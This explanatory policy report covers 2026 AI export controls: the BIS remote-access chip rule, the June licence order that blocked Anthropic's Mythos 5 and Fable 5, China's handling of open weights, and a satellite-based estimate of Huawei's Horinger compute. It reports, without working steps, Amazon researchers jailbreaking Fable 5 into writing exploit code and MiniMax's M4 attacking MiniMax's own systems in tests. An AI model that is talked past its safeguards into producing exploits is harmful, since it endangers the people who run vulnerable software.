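Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a chip seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use its chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s. The requirement also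 applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already serve them above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

BIS added a separate licence requirement for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies building there are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. BIS also threatened import restrictions and further controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

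Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the new rule is explicitly meant to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. But its limit of 760 H100s still allows both. A Chinese company could run 23 copies of Kimi K3 on that many chips. It could instead use them, at 40% of their rated speed, to do as much computation in about seven months as went into K2.5, which is slow for a company trying to keep up with the frontier but feasible.

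The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones that share work as a unit. A large training run needs chips that constantly exchange results, so a company would struggle to split it between unconnected sites. Inference is much easier to split, because each site can hold its own copies of the model and serve different customers. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule counts them together. If BIS reads "linked" narrowly, a Chinese company might rent just under the limit at many separate sites and run a model at large scale.

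The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its licence requirement for closed weights. BIS kept some of the chip provisions, including one that extends American jurisdiction to certain foreign-made chips wherever they are going. In June 2026 the government used a separate order to restrict two of Anthropic's hosted models.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as an important step to protect the American lead in AI in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect, and BIS is taking comments until January 2027.

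### Chinese models on American chips

The new rule depends on who the customer is. It does not restrict which models an American, European or Singaporean host may run, and many of these hosts run Chinese ones. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2026) count at least 16 companies headquartered outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon. American firms such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks rent space in data centres full of American chips and sell access to Chinese models running there. Nvidia publishes instructions for running several of these models on its hardware.

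American companies design nearly all the AI chips now in data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than half of the cloud market. Chinese developers would have trouble serving customers abroad without this hardware, because China has too few advanced chips to spare. When they publish their models' weights, other companies can supply the chips, and some developers, including Moonshot, still earn money from large companies that host their models.

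The Trump administration wants the world to use both American chips and American models. Bresnick and co-authors point out that its success in spreading the chips is undermining its effort to spread the models, because every new data centre can also run Chinese models. The administration could require hosts to drop Chinese models as a condition of getting chips, and it hinted at something like this in its May 2025 guidance. Compliance would be hard to check, since the chips work the same way whichever model they run, and the condition would give customers a reason to look for other suppliers.

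These arrangements also have a security advantage. When an American company hosts DeepSeek's model, the service remains under American jurisdiction, and users' data need not pass through China. If the American government barred Chinese models from American chips, some of their users would move to hosts in countries where it has less influence. Commercial rivalry is therefore a stronger reason to oppose hosting Chinese models than preventing misuse is.

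### Large clusters and small ones

Chip controls work best against activities that need many chips in one place, such as frontier training runs, which also need a building and a power supply that are hard to hide. Controls can also limit mass deployment. A country held to 50,000 H100s could run about 1,560 copies of Kimi K3, which might serve many customers but not an economy that relied on AI agents for much of its work. Controls that smugglers partly evade still limit deployment somewhat, because smuggled chips cost more and their supply is unreliable.

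Running a single copy of a downloaded model takes far less. Even the 32 H100s that hold K3 are far below the limits in the AI Diffusion Rule and its successor, and an international inspector would have little chance of finding them among the millions of AI chips in use. The smallest useful models don't need data-centre chips.

Limits on mass use also weaken over time unless governments tighten them. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year. If that continues, a country that kept the same 50,000 chips for two years could do about nine times as much work of a given quality by the end.

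## The June 2026 export order on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the order eighteen days later. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

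### The order and the reasons for it

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same model underneath. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

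The order was an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department has often sent these letters to chip companies about particular customers, but never one this broad. The order applied to everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including those employed by Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply (News Times, 2026).

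In the letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters reporter Freifeld. Lutnick did not explain how this might happen, but the government's supporters and unnamed officials were more specific. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that this jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies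 and agencies after block* also mentions a concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

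Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published any evidence against it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026). On the public evidence, the Amazon jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. A more serious jailbreak is still possible, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal one.

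### How access returned

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June with a second letter, which allowed listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

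In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

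Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked request to the older Opus 4.8, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with technical staff and computing power to help test them.

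The episode gave developers more reason to submit to the formally voluntary review that President Trump had set up by executive order ten days before Lutnick's first letter. Kessler warned at the House hearing that BIS has other "tools at our disposal" for restricting the models of developers who avoid the review, S&P Global reported. On 26 June, without any public licence order, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because the government had asked it to.

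Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear and fair procedures. A private letter to one company did not provide such procedures.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

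The deeper difficulty is deciding what Anthropic would have exported. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

| Possible export | Who would need a licence to receive it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | foreign employees who handle them | ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | foreign users who request them | Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers |
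| Access to the running model | every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

Export law covers some transfers within the United States. Under its "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The dispute is therefore over whether giving someone use of Fable 5 is a "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send questions and receive answers without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 BIS stated that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS's older opinions on cloud computing, which had left Chinese companies free to rent chips abroad, support the same reading. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed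 the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

On the other side, Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that export controls have always applied to intangible technology and software. On this reading, if a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. The government could also point to distillation, which may let a foreign company acquire some of the technology from the model's answers alone.

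Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument by comparing models to ordinary programs. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. The rule exempts object code even though an engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. The comparison understates the problem, because American officials say Chinese companies distil models on an industrial scale, while reconstructing source code is slow and difficult. Even so, distillation would justify limits on customers who collect answers in bulk, but it is a poor reason to cut off a foreign employee who asks a few questions a day.

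Under current law, the argument against treating ordinary use as an export seems stronger. But the government has a valid security concern, because a foreign attacker who can get a model to write working exploits does not need its weights. Reddie argues that the difference between exporting a technology and providing access to it will keep eroding, and doubts that a system built to control things can govern capabilities.

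A court may not settle the question soon. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the court has less reason to rule on whether it was lawful. BIS avoided the same question in its November chip rule by requiring a licence for the chips a data centre uses, instead of treating remote access as an export.

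### Where controls can still act on open weights

The order took effect quickly because every public copy of Fable 5 ran on servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners. No company can cut off access to an open-weight model in this way. Z.ai used this as a selling point when it released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes the company as writing that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules" and reports that its shares rose more than 30% in a day.

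Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, but argues that export controls can still work, though "only at the right chokepoints". The cases so far suggest that these might include the weights before publication, the chips that run the largest models and train their successors, and the distillation of American closed models. Controls at these points can delay the next model or limit how many copies people run, but they cannot recall a model that has already been published.

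The United States has little control over weights before publication, because most of the strongest open models come from China. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) cites Hugging Face figures showing that a Chinese company released the largest and most capable open model in almost every month of 2026. An American licence for publishing weights would therefore mainly restrict American developers, who are behind in open models. An essay in Just Security adds that export controls on open models would force developers to check everyone who downloads them, which would largely end open access. A criminal inside the United States could still obtain the models.

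### Banning Chinese models in the United States

The other option is to restrict the models Americans may use. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the government was considering restrictions on Chinese models, and that Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and other companies had signed an open letter supporting open models. In an earlier letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities as the Anthropic models the department had blocked.

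Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The easiest part would be forbidding American companies to host Chinese models, because there are few large hosts and they have a lot to lose. By August, Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to offer Kimi K3 on their clouds in return for up to 30% of the revenue, and a ban could stop those deals.

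A ban on downloads would be much harder to enforce. The government could order American websites to remove the files, but people could get them from sites abroad or from each other. Stopping private use would mean inspecting companies' servers and people's computers, and it is hard to tell from outside that someone is running a small model.

The government would also have to decide when a modified model stops being Chinese. Thomson Reuters has built a document-review model on Alibaba's Qwen, and the legal technology company Harvey has trained its own model on top of Kimi K3. A ban that covered such models would disrupt the American products that use them, but exempting them would let a company avoid the ban by making small changes to a Chinese model and renaming it.

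Export law is also poorly suited to keeping foreign models out. Harvard Law Review finds that an older executive order, which lets the government restrict technology from foreign adversaries, is a poor basis for the action against Anthropic because its purpose is to control imports. The order would fit a ban on Chinese models better, but the emergency powers behind it do not allow the President to restrict "informational materials", and a company challenging a ban could argue that model weights fall into that category.

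Even a fully enforced ban would do little to stop foreign attackers from using the models against American targets. It would make more sense as protection against hidden flaws in Chinese models, or as help for American developers, than as a way to stop misuse.

### Licensing weights and free speech

A licence requirement for weights means that a developer needs the government's permission before publishing them. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that restrict speech before publication, and a federal court treated source code as speech during the dispute over encryption.

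Weights are a harder case than source code, which programmers write and read to learn from each other. Training produces weights automatically, and nobody can read billions of numbers as text. A government could argue that it is regulating what the file does, much as it regulates a machine. But researchers publish weights as the result of their work, and others study and modify them to test ideas about how models behave. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

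American courts generally require licensing systems that restrict speech to have clear standards, quick decisions and a prompt chance to challenge a refusal in court. The June order would have been a poor model for such a system because Lutnick published no standard for granting a licence and set no date for a decision.

Proper procedures would slow the government down, but the delay matters less for weights than for a hosted model. A developer waiting for a licence has not yet published the weights, so the government loses little by taking a few weeks to explain its decision.

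### How much time the order could buy

A government that restricts a closed model gains time only until an open model with similar abilities appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed comparably to Mythos 5 in the British hacking tests, became available for download about five months after Mythos 5 came out. If the June order had stayed in force, anyone could still have downloaded a model with similar hacking skills by early November. The restriction might have delayed K3.1 Pro if Moonshot depended on answers from Anthropic's newest models, but no public evidence shows that Moonshot did.

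Five months could still be valuable if defenders used the restricted model to repair their systems. The June order initially prevented this by cutting off defenders along with everyone else. Institutions in about 15 countries had gained access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, but American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back when Lutnick relaxed the order. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its foreign partners.

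The case for restriction is therefore stronger when a closed model has an important ability that no open model has, and when trusted defenders can keep using it. The case was weak for the jailbreak that worried the government, since Kimi K2.7 could already do what the jailbreak allowed. An essay in Just Security similarly argues that export controls may delay rival states but can no longer determine which state leads in AI.

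### Whether users moved to open models

Use of Chinese models rose sharply in June. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* found that Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, processed 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June, more than twice as many as at the end of May and 78% more than American models. By mid-July they accounted for 58% of the tokens used by American companies on the platform, according to Fortune (2026).

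It is hard to tell how much of this the order caused. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones several times since February, and they held the top four places on OpenRouter in the week before the order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the same month. Price was another strong reason to switch, since a million output tokens cost $50 with Fable 5 and $3.48 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said the company had cut its AI spending nearly in half by moving much of its work to cheaper Chinese models and taking other measures.

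Traffic after the order also suggests that price mattered more. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, yet in August Chinese models still accounted for more than 60% of OpenRouter's traffic. Some customers may have stayed away because they feared another cut-off, but lower prices would have kept them on Chinese models anyway.

OpenRouter's data also overstate the shift in the wider market. Most of its users are engineers who can switch models easily, and a dollar buys about 14 times as many output tokens from V4-Pro as from Fable 5, so a large share of tokens can be a small share of spending. Nolan reports data from Ramp, which tracks business spending. Among businesses that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. But Anthropic gained more customers than any other company in July, reaching 43.5% of businesses. Fable 5 made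 up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, so few businesses may have depended on Fable 5.

The evidence from other countries is mostly reactions. Marc Warner, who heads the AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that almost nobody had previously taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously. The Decoder reported that the European Commission called for more technological independence. Yet 43% of respondents to a survey cited in the same Fortune article put cost and performance ahead of such concerns. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argues that losing the two models did Europe little immediate harm.

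Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Gordon, expected companies and governments to consider Chinese open models and also open or closed models from elsewhere, such as those of the French company Mistral. South Korea was already funding the development of its own models. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences, which would leave it dependent on another American company.

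## China's choice about publishing model weights

Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The main companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax. The US government cannot order them to keep their weights private, but the Chinese government can. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers from this that Beijing did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Beijing may judge later models differently. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on some AI models, and by December several companies were delaying or restricting their most capable releases.

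### From Xi's speech to the draft export controls

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risks. Webster disagrees. The second of Xi's four points was to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure "security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. China also promised "equal emphasis on development and security" in its 2023 regulation on generative AI. Webster concludes that the government wants both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

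China's existing rules are most detailed on AI services hosted inside the country, especially on censorship and monitoring. Limits on publishing weights were still under discussion in the summer of 2026. In early July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the options included barring public release.

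Chinese legal scholars had been working on a less drastic approach. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Developers would only have to notify regulators before publishing basic models. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would generally not publish technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar the release of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

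The draft export controls of 16 October follow a similar logic. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports.

| What a company provides abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Use of a hosted model through a website, app or programming interface (API) | not covered |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | not covered |
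| Models trained on "important data"; AI for finding software vulnerabilities | restricted |
| Models trained on "core data"; agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work; AI that generates malicious code | prohibited |

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The entries on data come from an explanation quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The entries on agents come from Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), and those on hacking tools come from EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

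Beijing's draft would control the transfer of a model but leave hosted access alone, which is almost the reverse of the American order on Fable 5. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that Beijing wants more oversight when a company licenses a model abroad or installs it on foreign servers.

The exemption for public technology does not settle how a model's first release is treated. Companies have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, although the rules are not yet final. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Next Web could not verify the post, and neither company immediately commented. If the post is accurate, Beijing treats at least some first releases as exports that need clearance.

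The draft did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November. A month later, however, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the companies delaying release of their frontier models' weights. MiniMax had just unveiled M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. In the company's tests, M4 broke published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken, and it combined software flaws to attack MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a few Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek published a policy that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

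Liu Wei, a researcher quoted by Ma, calls the new restrictions "self-initiated" and says companies are raising their standards for release, not abandoning openness. The companies may well have acted on their own, but a developer that has to register its exports has good reason to anticipate what the ministry wants.

### Why some companies publish and others do not

Z.ai kept its best model closed in 2024. Its product director, Li Zixuan, says the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed management's mind, because it showed that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from hosting it. Li says the company had to "expand the cake first and then take a bite". Li also says Z.ai has to publish its models to enter the American market, because customers there do not accept an API from a Chinese company.

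The shortage of chips gives Chinese companies another reason to publish weights, since foreign hosts can then supply the hardware to run the models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% as much computing power as the United States. Webster adds that the publicity helps start-ups attract investors and staff.

Larger companies have more to lose by giving models away. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max for paying customers. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to publish everything and managers put more weight on revenue from hosted access.

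In July, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters that it described as second only to Fable 5. But in mid-November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, claiming that the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Moonshot had published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

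The two companies' businesses probably explain much of the difference. Alibaba owns a large cloud service and can sell access to its best model itself, while Moonshot depends more on other companies' chips. Alibaba still publishes small models, such as the Qwen4 model that fits on a gaming card, and these can bring developers to its cloud. Revenue is enough to explain why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, but officials had discussed such restrictions with the company in July and may also have influenced the decision.

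### The case that China will keep publishing

China gains influence by giving models away. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help developing countries close the gap in AI. Cheung and Wang compare the organization to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, with access to models in place of loans. The Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin argues that countries using free Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a commercial strategy like Huawei's in telecoms, in which China gives away the weights, sells the technology around them and profits from the resulting dependence.

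Free models also put pressure on American companies' prices, which Webster suggests may appeal to Chinese leaders who resent the controls on chips. American export controls do not cover published weights, so they cannot stop this pressure.

Cheung and Wang also argue that published weights help Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware and let the government and army run models offline on classified data. These are good reasons for Chinese institutions to have the weights but weaker reasons to publish them, because a developer could share them privately with Huawei or a ministry.

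A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights poses little danger to China because most people lack the hardware to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and because the United States already has better models. The second reason is stronger than the first, since a criminal group could afford to rent enough hardware to run at least one copy of Kimi K3.

Webster doubts another common prediction, that Beijing will stop the publication of model weights to keep powerful AI from dissidents. Chinese platforms verify users' identities and monitor what they post, so a dissident with a capable model would still have trouble reaching many people without being traced.

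### The case that it will stop

Hacking is a more likely reason. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China may find models as capable as Mythos too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". Webster thinks this is entirely possible. The commerce ministry has said that the October controls are partly meant to prevent the misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. M4 suggests that Chinese models are now capable enough for such misuse to matter, and Chinese companies and agencies are as exposed to attack as anyone else.

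The military case for stopping publication is harder to assess. The draft would ban exports of agents built for national defence, but most published models are general-purpose. In *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, Li (2026) reported in July that Beijing was weighing controls on weights, training data and chip designs as its competition with Washington spread to the rules governing AI. At the July meetings, officials also raised the idea of punishing leaks and theft of AI technology under the National Security Law. This suggests that they regard some models as strategic assets, though nobody has shown that they consider any published model too useful to a foreign army.

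Some of the reasons for publishing may also weaken. If Chinese models overtake American ones, publishing them would give the United States better models than its own. If China makes enough chips to serve foreign customers itself, its companies will have less need for foreign firms to host their models.

For now, the evidence favours the tiered approach that Cheung and Wang predicted in August, in which Beijing would allow most releases while companies delay the most capable models or remove their most dangerous abilities. Beijing has less reason to end publication altogether, since it would lose influence abroad that it has only recently gained.

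### What other countries would lose

Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. An official at China's industry ministry put the cumulative total above 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). That is more than the number of people alive, so it must include many repeated or automated downloads. Developers have made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen, which is a better sign of real use. Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen, and Chinese models have also spread quickly in Africa and Latin America.

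These countries get a capable model without paying to train one. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights also suit governments because no supplier can withdraw them. But a country that relies on open weights still needs chips, and it will soon need a newer model to avoid falling behind.

If Chinese releases ended, a hospital or ministry could keep running the model it had already downloaded. For newer abilities, it would have to pay a Chinese or American company for hosted access, which either government could cut off. The Straits Times expects that restrictions on Chinese models would raise costs for many businesses. Security teams would also lose access to better open models for emergencies like the one at Hugging Face. Criminals would be limited in the same way unless they got into closed models, but hackers working for the American or Chinese government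 would not be.

Governments that depend on these models therefore have reason to plan for several outcomes. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from India's Takshashila Institution, proposes five explanations for China's policy, several of which may hold at once, and uses them to consider what could happen next and how that would affect India.

### Who else could publish

Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* names Poolside and Reflection in the United States and Mistral in France among the start-ups working on open models. It argues that people will adopt the best models wherever they come from, so American models would spread widely if they were as good as Chinese ones. Amazon is currently closer than these start-ups to replacing China as the source of the best open models, as its open model, Ergo, is about three months behind K3.1 Pro.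 Mistral would find it harder to build a leading model because it is outside the two countries that train frontier models.

American developers have the chips but less reason to publish weights. The leading ones earn money from hosted access, and Webster observes that they keep even older models closed. An open letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) urges the United States to build a strong open ecosystem. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls on the government to make safer open models a national priority rather than leave the field to China.

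Such a programme would make other countries less dependent on Beijing, but it would do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Attackers could download an American model as easily as a Chinese one and remove its refusals.

### How much the lag would grow

Suppose that no Chinese company publishes a stronger model than K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December. The existing copies keep working, but the frontier moves on, so the lag grows by a day every day. If Amazon keeps publishing models that are 177 days behind the frontier, one of them will match K3.1 Pro after 177 − 93 = 84 days. From then on the lag stays at 177 days. After t days without a Chinese release, it is

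lag = min(93 + t, 177) days.

If Amazon and every other developer also stopped publishing weights, the lag would keep growing and reach 458 days after a year. METR's measure of task length, which doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, gives a rough idea of the difference in ability.

| Situation after one year | Lag in months | Length of task the best closed model can complete, relative to the best open one |
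|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies keep publishing at the present lag | 3 | 1.5 times |
| Chinese companies stop, Amazon keeps its pace | 6 | 2.1 times |
| Everyone stops | 15 | 6.7 times |

On these figures, Beijing acting alone could add only about three months to the lag. Requiring Chinese companies to wait before publishing could add no more than that, because after 84 days Amazon's model would be as good as theirs. Three more months would still help defenders by roughly doubling the present lag.

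The estimate depends on one day's figures for two models and assumes that Amazon's behavior won't change. If Amazon learns from the models and methods that Chinese companies publish, it might fall further behind without them. It might also publish less without Chinese competition, or more if it saw a chance to win the Chinese companies' users. To lengthen the lag much beyond six months, the American and Chinese governments would both have to restrain their own developers. The two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026, but limits on publishing weights would require far more from both.

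Even if the publication of weights stopped completely, people outside the leading companies could still become more capable. They could fine-tune K3.1 Pro, connect it to better tools and run it on cheaper hardware each year. The Chinese draft leaves hosted access open, so foreign developers could also distil newer Chinese models. Weights that companies kept private would become more valuable to thieves.

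The American and Chinese governments would lose little, because companies in their own countries would still have the newest models. Everyone else would be further behind, including criminals, small companies and most of the world's governments. MiniMax's plan for M4 is a small example, since a few Chinese institutions will get abilities that the public version lacks.

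## Huawei's Horinger data centre and the capacity to run AI at scale

The number of copies of an open-weight model a country can run depends on its data centres. Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, its power use at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the capacity.

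### How Epoch AI made the estimate

Satellites cannot photograph the chips inside a building, so *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) starts with the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, and the type, size and number of cooling units show roughly how much heat a building can remove.

The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone's buildings have few cooling towers, so they probably do not house powerful AI chips, which need far more cooling than ordinary servers. The other two zones had four buildings that appeared finished, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

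Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed coloured ghost images around the fans, which indicated that the blades were moving. Three of the buildings were in operation by August 2026, and Epoch AI expects the fourth to follow in late December. To allow for empty racks, Epoch AI applied a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area, which lowers the total for the four buildings to about 216 megawatts, including 170 for the three in operation.

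The last step was to work out which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that chips went into service about four months after Huawei sold them, and matched its sales to the date each building opened. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 0.76 times the processing speed of an H100, so

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents,

and the 910Bs add a little more.

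Every step in the estimate adds uncertainty, and the 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. In a broad search of China's main data-centre hubs, Epoch AI found only two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

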